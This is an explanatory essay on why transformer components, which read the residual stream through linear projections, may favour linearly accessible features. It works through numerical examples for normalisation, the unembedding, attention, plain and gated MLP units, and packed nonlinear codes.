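# Why linear readers in a transformer favour linear features

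## The residual stream and what it means for a feature to be linear

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers who study the internals of these models keep finding that a property of the text, such as its sentiment or language, corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. They call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. It is not obvious why a deep and highly nonlinear system would represent information so simply. One proposed explanation is that every component of a transformer takes in its input through a linear projection, so it cannot immediately use a property that the projection fails to extract.

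### A running sum of vectors

At every token position a transformer maintains a vector, that is, a list of d numbers. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. A series of blocks then modifies it. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each of these layers computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there, so the contents at any depth are

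x = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last block, a linear map called the unembedding converts x into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's next-token prediction.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. Its dimension d can range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This is still small compared with what the layers could write to it, since a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A vector that one layer adds stays in the sum until some later layer adds its negative.

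The formula omits normalisation, which most transformers apply to x before each layer processes it. Elhage and colleagues argue that it can be left out because, apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, it amounts to a fixed linear map plus a constant, which the layer's own weights can absorb. The terms in the sum correspond to layers rather than to properties of the text. Each layer's output is a nonlinear function of its input, so adding the outputs does not by itself place a property such as "this text is a question" along a single direction.

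The dot product determines what a layer can take from x. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If d = 3, the stream holds x = (3, 1, 5), and a layer has the weights b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then b · x = 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6. Because b has length 1, 2.6 is also how far x extends in the direction of b (the length of its projection onto b). A change to x affects the dot product only through its component along b. Adding 2b = (1.2, 1.6, 0) to x raises the dot product by 2, to 4.6. Adding (−4, 3, 7) instead leaves it at 2.6, even though this vector is much longer, because it is at right angles to b (their dot product is −2.4 + 2.4 + 0 = 0).

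In transformer papers, a linear projection usually means multiplying x by a matrix. This takes the dot product of x with each row of the matrix. The queries, keys and values of an attention layer, the neurons of an MLP and the unembedding all begin with such a multiplication, and "reader" here means any of them.

### Features as functions of the text

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text. The number might indicate whether the text is a question, has positive sentiment, is about dogs, or should be followed by a number. The value depends on the text alone, so a feature exists whether or not any model stores it.

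This is a very broad definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hesitated over a similar one because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, even though it is also a function of the input. They also hesitated to require that features be understandable to humans, since a model might discover an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They provisionally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

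The broad definition is enough to work out what a reader can extract. Under this definition, though, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, as Elhage and colleagues also noted. Defining the features as the d coordinates of x makes any representation linear. The hypothesis therefore has content only for features chosen on other grounds. These features need not be simple functions of the text. Whether a text is a question is almost certainly a nonlinear function of its tokens, but linearity concerns only the step from the feature's value to the vector in the stream.

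### Linear representation and linear accessibility

On a given text, m features have values z₁, …, zₘ. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that earlier researchers had often treated as equivalent.

Linear representation is a claim about how the vector comes about. Each feature has a fixed vector aᵢ, its writing direction, and the stream is the weighted sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

or x = Az for short, where the columns of the matrix A are the writing directions.

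Features are linearly accessible if each can be read out of x with a fixed vector bᵢ, its reading direction, such that bᵢ · x differs from zᵢ by less than some small ε on every text under consideration. The same bᵢ has to work for every text because a trained model's weights do not change from one text to the next.

A feature's reading direction need not equal its writing direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", in two dimensions. To put numbers on it, let the writing directions be a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text with cat = 2 and happy = 3 gives

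x = 2 · (1, 0) + 3 · (1, 1) = (5, 3).

Reading "cat" with its own writing direction gives 5, which is wrong by 3, because "happy" leaks into the result. Researchers call this error interference. The reading direction b_cat = (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, which is exact, and b_happy = (0, 1) gives 3, also exact. The trick is that b_cat is at right angles to a_happy, and b_happy to a_cat. The angle between the two writing directions does not enter into it. In general

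bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j,

so accurate reading requires bᵢ · aᵢ to be close to 1 and the other terms to add up to almost nothing.

Garg and colleagues construct extreme examples of this, in which all the writing directions point almost the same way, all the reading directions point almost the same way, and each feature's own reading and writing directions are nearly at right angles, yet every feature remains readable. They add one large shared vector to all the writing directions and a different one, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the reading directions, so the shared parts contribute little to any dot product. This requires longer vectors. If every aᵢ and bᵢ has length 1, then as ε shrinks, each feature's reading and writing directions must converge and different features must become orthogonal.

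Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the two vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. Suppose we stretch the second coordinate of the example by a factor of 10. The stream becomes (5, 30) and a_happy becomes (1, 10). To keep the reading at 5 − 3 = 2, the second coordinate of b_cat must shrink by the same factor, so b_cat becomes (1, −0.1). The angle between the two writing directions grows from 45 degrees to about 84, but every reading stays the same. Normalisation aside, a transformer whose weights compensate for the stretch computes the same function. The angle between writing directions is therefore, on its own, poor evidence about what the rest of the model can read.

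Linear representation does not guarantee accessibility. For example, two yes/no features can be stored in a single dimension as x = z₁ + 2z₂. The four combinations give x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so x determines both features, and the representation is linear by definition. But z₁ is on when x is 1 or 3 and off when x is 0 or 2, and no multiple of x follows that pattern. This example stores more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition does not always fail this badly.

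The second feature in the example fails more subtly. A threshold on x detects it perfectly, since z₂ is on exactly when x exceeds 1.5, but the multiple of x that best approximates its value, x/3, is off by as much as 1/3. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a hyperplane can separate from features that a linear function recovers with small error on every input, and warns that a network cannot easily use features that are only separable. The error matters when a later component combines several readings. Suppose it adds three readings like this one to test whether any of three features is on. If all three are off, each can still read 1/3, for a total of 1. If one is on, it can read 2/3 while the other two read 0, which gives a lower total even though a feature is on.

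A feature can also be accessible without being linearly represented. If x = (z₁, z₁z₂), the reading direction (1, 0) recovers z₁ exactly, although x is not a sum of z₁ and z₂ times fixed vectors. Counting the product z₁z₂ as its own feature would make the representation linear, so linearity again depends on which features are listed. Garg and colleagues leave open how far a network could exploit such arrangements.

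Researchers also choose how strictly to define "recovers". Garg and colleagues bound the error on every text with at most k active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, keeps the fixed linear decoder but allows it to fail with a small probability. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, and so tolerates a few large errors if the fit is good overall. The number of features that a stream of a given width can hold varies considerably with the standard used.

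### Features with more than one dimension

The definitions above give each feature one number and one vector. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-authored, had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim much deeper. It means that features combine by addition and that a stronger presence of the same feature scales its vector, making it longer without changing its direction. A feature can meet both conditions and still have more than one dimension.

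The days of the week are the usual example of a feature that needs more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite work in which models represent them on a circle, a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can replace. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane of the circle. A day at angle θ, present with intensity r, then contributes r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v) to the stream. Dot products with u and v recover r cos θ and r sin θ, which together determine the day and its intensity. A reader limited to one dot product can use Tuesday's direction, but if the seven days are evenly spaced, Monday and Wednesday will register at 62 percent of Tuesday's value at the same intensity.

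Olah was aware of this difficulty. The vectors for nearby points on a curve are nearly parallel, and he suspected that models may bend such features into more complicated shapes to tell neighbours apart. He considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can retrieve a feature's intensity up to some noise, which is close to what Garg and colleagues later called linear accessibility. He left it out because he was unsure how to formalise it and whether it belonged in the definition. For one-dimensional features that are well separated, the third condition follows from the other two.

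### The argument from linear readers

With these terms in place, the argument has three steps.

1. Every component that takes input from the residual stream begins with a linear projection of it.
2. A component can therefore use a feature at once only if the feature is linearly accessible. Any other code needs further computation to unpack it first.
3. Training therefore favours weights that make useful features linearly accessible.

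Elhage and colleagues stated this argument briefly in 2022. If the stream represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next layer can select that feature, which then consistently excites or inhibits the neuron. The model cannot do this "in a single step" if the representation is nonlinear. They also gave two other reasons to expect linear features, so the hypothesis does not rest on this argument alone. A neuron that matches a template naturally fires more strongly when the match is better, and separate directions may help a model generalise from less data.

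The argument also supports only part of the hypothesis. Its second step concerns accessibility, and the z₁z₂ example showed that a feature can be accessible in a stream that is not a weighted sum of feature vectors. The full claim x = Az needs a further premise about how layers write to the stream.

Those who accept the first two steps still disagree about the strength of the third. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network can build nonlinear representations and use several layers to extract information from them. Their intuition is only that this is generally inefficient. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) replace "favours" with "requires". They argue that training determines how a model learns its representations, but the architecture constrains what form these can take, and any feature that passes through a linear interface must lie in a subspace that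 stays the same across contexts. Their theorem covers features they call communicable, a term whose definition includes being recoverable through a linear interface, so the theorem's scope depends on how many of the features a model uses are communicable. A more sceptical view is also possible, because the projection is only the first thing a component does. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to the result, and attention multiplies queries by keys. If those later operations can do enough of the decoding, linear readers guarantee rather little about how the stream represents features.

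## What each component of a transformer can read in one step

Every component starts by taking dot products with the residual stream. Some components then pass the results on unchanged, some compare them with a threshold, and some multiply two of them together before writing back to the stream. "One step" means the dot products plus the operation that immediately follows, within a single attention head or MLP neuron. A component that does less after the dot products depends more on each feature having its own reading direction.

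### Normalisation

In most transformers, the dot products involve a rescaled copy of x rather than x itself. RMSNorm, the simpler of two common methods and the subject of *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates:

x̂ = x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d).

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, the gain, which one can fold into the next component's weights. Because RMS(2x) = 2 · RMS(x), the vectors x and 2x produce the same x̂, so x̂ keeps the direction of x but not its length.

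A feature's reading therefore depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose d = 2 and a feature has the value 3 in the first coordinate. If the second coordinate is 4, RMS(x) is 3.54 and the feature's reading is 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. If the second coordinate is 12, RMS(x) is 8.75 and the reading falls to 0.34. Dividing by RMS(x) doesn't change the sign of a reading, since RMS(x) is positive, or the ratio between two readings of the same vector. But a feature that is linearly accessible in x, as Garg and colleagues define it, is also linearly accessible in x̂ only if RMS(x) is about the same on every text. Otherwise a fixed dot product recovers the value only up to a positive factor that varies from text to text.

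LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the average of the d coordinates from each of them. Like RMSNorm, it gives the same output when a single input is rescaled, as *Layer Normalization* (2016) showed. Elhage and colleagues note that the subtraction is a fixed linear map that zeroes out one dimension. No reader in a LayerNorm model could detect a feature written by adding the same number to all d coordinates. RMSNorm has no such dimension because it leaves out the subtraction, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes.

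Normalisation also restricts how one can change the stream's coordinates. Stretching one coordinate and shrinking the matching weights preserves every dot product with x, but it changes RMS(x) and therefore the readings of x̂. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves the length of x. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, observes that plain RMSNorm commutes exactly with rotations, while a learned gain between the stream and the next weights only partly commutes with them. Rotations preserve angles, so in a normalised model the angles between writing directions are less arbitrary than the stretching example suggests.

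### The unembedding

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row w_t for each vocabulary token, and the dot product w_t · x̂ is that token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The total is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in any comparison between two of them:

log p(s) − log p(t) = (w_s − w_t) · x̂.

If the right-hand side is 2, token s is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as token t. The log-probability of a single token is not linear in x̂, because there the total does not cancel.

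No layer follows the unembedding, so the log-odds between any two tokens must themselves be linearly accessible in x̂. Suppose the odds of one word over another should depend on whether exactly one of two properties holds. Giving each property its own direction is not enough, because no dot product can compute "exactly one" from those two directions. An earlier layer has to compute the combination and write it to the stream in a form that a dot product can read.

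*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* criticises calling the stream linear but accepts that predictions are log-linear in the last layer. It adds that this fact has helped researchers work out the width of proprietary models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of d = 768, the 50,000 logits for any text are linear functions of the same 768 numbers, so logit vectors from any number of texts span at most 768 dimensions.

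The final normalisation still affects the result. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives the vector along which a layer's output raises a token's logit relative to the vocabulary average as w_t minus the average row of W_U, multiplied by the gain and divided by the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates. That standard deviation varies between texts, so the vector's length does too, but its direction stays the same. If unrelated features double the scale of the stream while (w_s − w_t) · x stays the same, log-odds of 2 shrink to 1, and a token that was 7.4 times as likely as its rival becomes 2.7 times as likely. Saurez and colleagues' theorem leaves out this factor by assuming that the logits are a linear function of the raw stream.

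### Values

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position j it computes a value vector W_V x̂_j. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using the attention weights A_ij, and maps the result back into the stream at position i:

output at i = the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x̂_j.

With the attention weights held fixed, this is linear in every x̂_j. To illustrate, Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. Normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Saurez and colleagues count only this value path and the unembedding as linear interfaces, so their theorem does not depend on what queries, keys or MLP neurons do.

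The value map also discards most of the stream, because a head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. If the head has 64 and the stream has 768, a subspace of at least 704 dimensions has no influence on what the head moves.

Moving a feature requires less than using it. A head that attends to a single position can copy a nonlinear code to another position intact, provided the code lies within the dimensions the head reads. But averaging across positions can corrupt the code. In the earlier example, the code z₁ + 2z₂ packs two yes/no features into one number. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions. At one, only z₁ is on, so the code is 1. At the other, both features are on, so the code is 3. The average is 2, which is the code for "z₁ off, z₂ on", although z₁ was on at both positions. If each feature had been linearly accessible, a linear reader could have recovered the correct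 averages, 1 for z₁ and 0.5 for z₂. A head also needs linear access to move z₁ without z₂.

The information a head moves from a position cannot depend on the destination, except that the weight A_ij scales it. Elhage and colleagues found errors in small models that reflect this limit. If a head attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it contributes the same information from "keep" either way.

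### Queries and keys

The attention weights come from a score for each pair of positions. The head computes a query W_Q x̂_i at the position that receives information and a key W_K x̂_j at each position that might supply it. The score is their dot product, divided by a constant that is omitted here:

s_ij = x̂_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x̂_j.

A softmax over j turns these scores into the weights A_ij. If q_r and k_r are the r-th rows of W_Q and W_K, the score is the sum over r of (q_r · x̂_i)(k_r · x̂_j), with one term for each dimension of the head. Chen and colleagues call this a bilinear read. The score is linear in the stream at either position when the other is held fixed, and quadratic in the two together.

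An attention head can compare properties at two positions by multiplying them. Suppose position i stores a property a = ±1 and position j stores b = ±1, each along its own direction. The head can compute the score ab, which is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ. A dot product with the stream at a single position can't compute this score. The head still needs a to be linearly readable at position i and b at position j.

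On the key side, a head reads position j along the direction W_Kᵀ W_Q x̂_i, which changes with the query's input x̂_i. The reading direction can therefore vary between texts, but the relevant information must lie within the fixed subspace the head's keys cover. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, two products are enough to give a score proportional to the cosine of the angle between the day at i and the day at j. One head can then favour matching days without a separate reading direction for each day.

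An attention head with 64 dimensions computes each score as a sum of at most 64 products. To match far more than 64 categories, it has to represent them with overlapping vectors, which produces nonzero scores between some categories that do not match. Adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the softmax output, so a feature at query position i affects the attention weights only if it multiplies something that varies among the keys.

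A position can also attend to itself, in which case i = j and the score can contain the product of two features, a and b, stored in the same vector. If a competing position has a fixed score of 0, the position attends mostly to itself when a and b agree and mostly to the competitor when they differ. The attention weight on the competitor then represents the exclusive-or of a and b, and the values can carry this result into the stream.

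None of this requires a learned query projection, because the attention score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K. *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* (Karbevski, 2026) reports that models trained with W_Q fixed to the identity match standard ones. In those models, each head's query is a block of the residual stream's coordinates. This redundancy led Karbevski to try replacing the linear query projection with a nonlinear one.

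Many models also apply rotary position encoding, which EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* credits to Jianlin Su. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the formula that *CRoPE* (2026) gives, only the difference between the two rotations remains, so the score becomes

s_ij = x̂_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K x̂_j,

where R_{j−i} is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Suppose that one pair of coordinates turns by 30 degrees per position and that the query and key both equal (1, 0) before rotation. The score is then 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one, 0 at distance three and −1 at distance six.

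With rotary encoding, the score for any fixed distance is still bilinear and has the same rank limit, so the same features must be accessible in the stream, except position. Elhage and colleagues note that position no longer has to be a feature there. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. According to *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025), the unrotated part then matches content regardless of position.

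### A plain MLP neuron

A neuron in a plain MLP takes one dot product, adds a constant c and applies a nonlinear function φ:

h = φ(w · x̂ + c).

The classic choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is active when w · x̂ exceeds −c. The vectors that meet this condition fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For the raw stream, the condition is w · x > −c · RMS(x), so the cut-off depends on the stream's overall scale unless c is zero. In the earlier example, a neuron with a cut-off of 0.5 is active when it reads 0.85 but not when it reads 0.34, even though the feature's value is 3 both times.

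Half-spaces cover many useful combinations. For example, if a and b are linearly accessible and each equal to ±1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes a logical "and", giving 1 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise. Detecting a feature also requires less than full linear accessibility. In the code z₁ + 2z₂, a threshold is enough to detect z₂ but not z₁.

The exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two properties holds, which in the ±1 notation means ab = −1. No half-space contains exactly the cases where a and b agree. To see why, let p(a, b) = ua + vb + c be the neuron's input for weights u and v. Then

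p(1, 1) + p(−1, −1) = 2c = p(1, −1) + p(−1, 1).

If both agreeing cases lay above some cut-off and both disagreeing cases below it, the agreeing cases would have a larger sum than the disagreeing cases, but the two sums are equal. Swapping "above" and "below" leads to the same contradiction.

The proof covers any φ that never decreases, which includes ReLU but not GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives with a shallow dip. SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)) is negative for all negative t and returns towards zero as t becomes very negative, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) sets out. One SiLU neuron can use both sides of this dip to distinguish whether a and b agree. With weights of 0.5 on a and b and a constant of −1.5, its input is −0.5 or −2.5 when they agree, and its output is about −0.19 either way. When they differ, the input is −1.5 and the output is −0.27.

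This separates agreement from disagreement with a single neuron, but the gap is less than 0.09 and fragile. If other features raise the neuron's input by 1, the disagreeing cases give −0.19, which falls between the 0.31 and −0.27 of the two agreeing cases. A half-space fairly describes what a neuron can read reliably when the stream carries many features, but it is not a strict limit for every activation function. The limit also doesn't apply to a whole MLP block, because several neurons can compute an exclusive-or even with ReLU.

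### A gated MLP unit

Many recent language models replace the plain neuron with a unit that takes two dot products. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several designs of this kind. In SwiGLU, the best known of them, a unit has a gate vector g and an input vector u and computes

h = Swish(g · x̂) · (u · x̂).

Swish is the same function as SiLU in this setting (*Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning*, 2023). The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists OLMo as another user and notes that Gemma uses GeGLU, which replaces Swish with GELU.

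Let the gate vector read a and the input vector read b. Since Swish(1) = 0.73 and Swish(−1) = −0.27, the unit gives:

| a | b | ab | Swish(a) · b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.73 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.27 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.27 |

The output already has the sign of ab in all four cases, so one gated unit can read the exclusive-or, which a ReLU neuron cannot. The outputs differ in size because Swish shrinks negative numbers more than positive ones. A smaller gate weight reduces this difference. With a gate input of 0.1a and an output weight of 20, the output is 1.05b when a = +1 and −0.95b when a = −1, which is within 5 percent of ab.

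A second unit removes the error altogether. It takes −a through its gate and b through its input vector, and its output enters the stream with a minus sign. Together the two units compute

Swish(a) · b − Swish(−a) · b = ab.

This relies on the identity Swish(t) − Swish(−t) = t, which *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proves for both SiLU and GELU. Since Swish(t) = t · σ(t), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the left-hand side equals t(σ(t) + σ(−t)), and the two σ terms add up to 1. The derivation also holds when a and b are not ±1, so a pair of gated units can multiply any two numbers that are linearly accessible in x̂. Without the Swish, a single unit multiplies the two dot products and gives ab exactly. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* also includes this version, under the name "bilinear".

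Plain neurons can also multiply, though less directly. *Approximation with SiLU Networks* (2025) uses the identity ab = ¼((a + b)² − (a − b)²) and approximates the squares with SiLU neurons. A layer of four neurons can bring the error below any chosen level, as long as a and b stay within a fixed range.

*Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) proves that no single SwiGLU unit without added constants can reproduce a GELU neuron exactly, so a gated unit is not simply a more powerful version of a plain neuron. The two grow at different rates. When the gated unit's two dot products are large and positive, doubling both roughly quadruples its output, whereas doubling a large positive input to a GELU neuron only doubles the output.

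The second step of the argument from linear readers is that a component can immediately use only linearly accessible features. Gated units weaken this step. If the stream stores only a and b, along separate directions, then their product ab is not linearly accessible, but a gated unit can still use it immediately. For models with gated units, such as LLaMA, the step should require only that a and b each be linearly accessible.

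The sign of a unit's output still cannot track every feature. In the code z₁ + 2z₂, the feature z₁ is off, on, off and on as the code takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the output would have to change sign three times to track z₁. Each of the unit's two factors changes sign at most once along a line, even with added constants, so the output changes sign at most twice.

### From the most to the least linear reader

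The table below ranks readers by how they treat the normalised vector at one position while the vectors at all other positions stay fixed. In the last column, a and b are two ±1 features stored along separate directions at that position.

| Reader | What it computes | As a function of x̂ at one position | Can it read the exclusive-or of a and b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (w_s − w_t) · x̂ | Linear | No |
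| Values | A_ij W_O W_V x̂_j | Linear for fixed attention weights | No |
| Queries and keys | x̂_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x̂_j | Linear, or quadratic if the position attends to itself | Only if the position attends to itself |
| Plain MLP neuron | φ(w · x̂ + c) | Nonlinear function of one dot product | Not with ReLU; weakly with GELU or SiLU |
| Gated MLP unit | Swish(g · x̂) · (u · x̂) | Product of two reads, one passed through Swish | Yes: its sign with one unit, its exact value with two |

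## The view that linear features are the cheapest to read

A gated unit can decode a little as it reads, and a whole MLP block can decode much more, so a transformer could store features in nonlinear codes and still use them. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, gives several arguments and a small numerical example to support the intuition that this is generally inefficient, but does not prove it.

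This view rests on the observation that linear maps make up the vast majority of a network's computation. In an MLP with d = 768 and 3,072 neurons, the two weight matrices require about 4.7 million multiplications per token, while the network evaluates the activation function only 3,072 times. These nonlinear operations are still essential, since without them the MLP would reduce to a single matrix. But linear maps compute weighted sums, and a weighted sum can directly use a feature stored along a direction.

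### Three benefits

One benefit that Elhage and colleagues list is that neurons respond more strongly to better matches. The MLP multiplies a neuron's output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream. If the output tracks how strongly a text resembles a question, the stream receives the feature's value times a writing direction, which is what linear representation requires. The argument from linear readers lacks a premise about writing, and this supplies part of it, but only for features that a neuron, or a weighted sum of neurons, already tracks.

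Another benefit of linear features is linear accessibility, on which the argument from linear readers depends. The remaining benefit is statistical efficiency, an idea that Elhage and colleagues associate especially with Yoshua Bengio. If a feature has its own direction, a reader that learns to respond to that direction will also respond to it in texts unlike any in the training data. Elhage and colleagues say only that linear features may allow this kind of generalisation.

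### The price of packing two bits

The packed code from earlier, t = z₁ + 2z₂, shows what these benefits are worth. Writing this code costs nothing extra, because one neuron can add 1 along the direction when z₁ is on and another can add 2 when z₂ is on. The costs come with reading. One threshold is enough for z₂, but z₁, which alternates as t rises, takes three ReLU neurons:

z₁ = ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1) + 2ReLU(t − 2).

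At t = 3, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Two neurons are not enough, because a weighted sum of two ReLUs of t cannot rise, fall and rise again.

The MLP must write the decoded value back to the stream before other components can read it, so a component that needs z₁ must be in a later layer. Suppose a neuron should detect when z₁ and a third feature z₃ are both on. ReLU(z₁ + z₃ − 1) does this with one neuron in one layer if each feature has its own direction, but the same test takes four neurons and two layers if z₁ is packed.

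A model can use slightly fewer neurons, because t is never negative and so ReLU(t) equals t, which the stream already holds. Two neurons can compute z₂ = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) and write it along a new direction. A single dot product then gives z₁ = t − 2z₂. But the stream now uses two dimensions for two bits, so packing saves a dimension only until the model decodes the bits. If a model packed two bits into every dimension, unpacking them all at once would take half the neurons of a typical MLP layer, which has four neurons per dimension. The result would also contain twice as many numbers as the stream has dimensions.

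The same example illustrates statistical efficiency. Suppose the training texts contain z₁ alone, z₂ alone or neither, but never both. If each feature has its own direction, only one linear function plus a constant gives the right value of z₁ in all three cases, and it also gives the right value, 1, when both features are on. With the packed code, ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1) fits the three training cases, but when both features are on (t = 3), it gives −1 instead of 1.

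### More bits in one dimension

Packing b bits into one number requires 2^b levels, so within a fixed range each extra bit roughly halves the distance between levels. A fixed range is a reasonable assumption because normalisation limits how much a model gains by making its vectors longer.

The table below uses a range from 0 to 3. An error is tolerable if it is less than half the distance between neighbouring levels. In the last column, each bit has its own perpendicular direction, but the length of the whole vector is limited to 3, so each bit has a range of 3/√b.

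| Bits | ReLU neurons to decode all bits in one layer | Tolerable error, packed | Tolerable error, one direction per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.006 | 0.53 |

Extra layers can reduce the number of neurons. Each layer can use two neurons to detect the largest remaining bit and subtract its contribution from the code, leaving a shorter code for the next layer. Eight bits then take 14 neurons over seven layers, instead of 255 in one layer. The tolerance stays the same because the levels are just as close together.

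Interference alone can exceed these tolerances. Suppose that 20 other features are active, each with the value 1, in a stream of 400 dimensions. If their writing directions are random unit vectors, their overlaps with the packed direction have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the total interference has a standard deviation of about 0.05 × √20 = 0.22. This interference exceeds the packed code's tolerance in about 1 in 40 texts for two bits, 1 in 3 for three bits and 2 in 3 for four bits. For two bits on separate directions, the interference on either reading exceeds the tolerance only a few times in a million. Vompa points out that interference and independent noise share the same tolerance because their variances add, so any other noise makes errors more likely.

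### Elhage and colleagues' own example

The appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a code for two continuous values, p and q, each at least 0 and less than 1. It packs them into a single number,

t = (⌊Zp⌋ + q) / Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, p = 0.37 and q = 0.52, this gives t = (3 + 0.52) / 10 = 0.352. The first decimal place gives p to within a tenth, and the remaining digits give q exactly. A larger Z stores p more precisely but makes q more sensitive to noise, because an error in t becomes Z times as large in q.

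A network cannot compute the rounding exactly, because rounding makes sudden jumps and a network's output changes continuously. Elhage and colleagues therefore replace each jump with a steep slope of width ε. They compare the resulting nonlinear code with two linear ways of compressing p and q into one number, keeping only one of them or storing their average. On uniformly random values, the nonlinear code has a lower mean squared error even when Z is only 3 and ε is as large as 0.1. With perfect jumps and Z = 3, the mean squared error per value would be about 0.005, compared with 0.042 for either linear method.

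The nonlinear code is more accurate but harder to use. Elhage and colleagues estimate that compressing and decompressing two numbers takes 12 neurons for each of the Z segments, or 36 when Z = 3. They also suspect that gradient descent would have difficulty finding such a code, because the network has to approximate the jumps with finely tuned weights, and the compression and decompression have to match. Most of the model's computation is linear, so it has to decompress the values before it can do much with them.

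The comparison leaves out superposition, the strongest linear alternative, because superposition can't work with only one dimension and both values always present. Garg and colleagues prove that in a wide stream where few features are active at a time, nearly perpendicular directions can give linear access to a number of features that grows exponentially with the width. A packed code should therefore be compared with an extra direction that adds some interference, rather than with a whole extra dimension. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition does better in large models, but they call this "just intuition" and allow that nonlinear compression might scale competitively.

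### Small disturbances and small errors

The code for p and q is also sensitive to small errors. If p = 0.35 and q = 0.98, then t = 0.398. An error of 0.004 raises t to 0.402, and q is then read as 0.02 instead of 0.98. In a linear code, an error vector e changes a feature's reading by b · e, where b is the reading direction. This change is small whenever e is small, and it does not depend on which features are active.

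Vompa uses this difference to argue for linear codes. An extreme alternative would store only the active features, each as a value and an index number. If three of 10,000 features are active, six numbers are enough. But if the decoder misreads index 417 as 418, it assigns the value to an unrelated feature and loses the original one. Vompa adds that such discontinuities make training by gradient descent intractable, though not impossible. Packing features into the bits of a number has the same problem. In an eight-bit code, levels 127 and 128 differ in all eight bits, so an error of one level can change every feature stored there.

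Codes without jumps can be fragile too, because interference can change how much a feature affects the result. Suppose a later component uses the square of a reading z + e, where e is interference from other features. Raising z from 0 to 1 increases the square by 1 + 2e, which is 1.4 when e = 0.2 but 0.6 when e = −0.2. The reading itself increases by 1 in both cases. When many features are active in the stream at once, e is rarely zero and varies from text to text.

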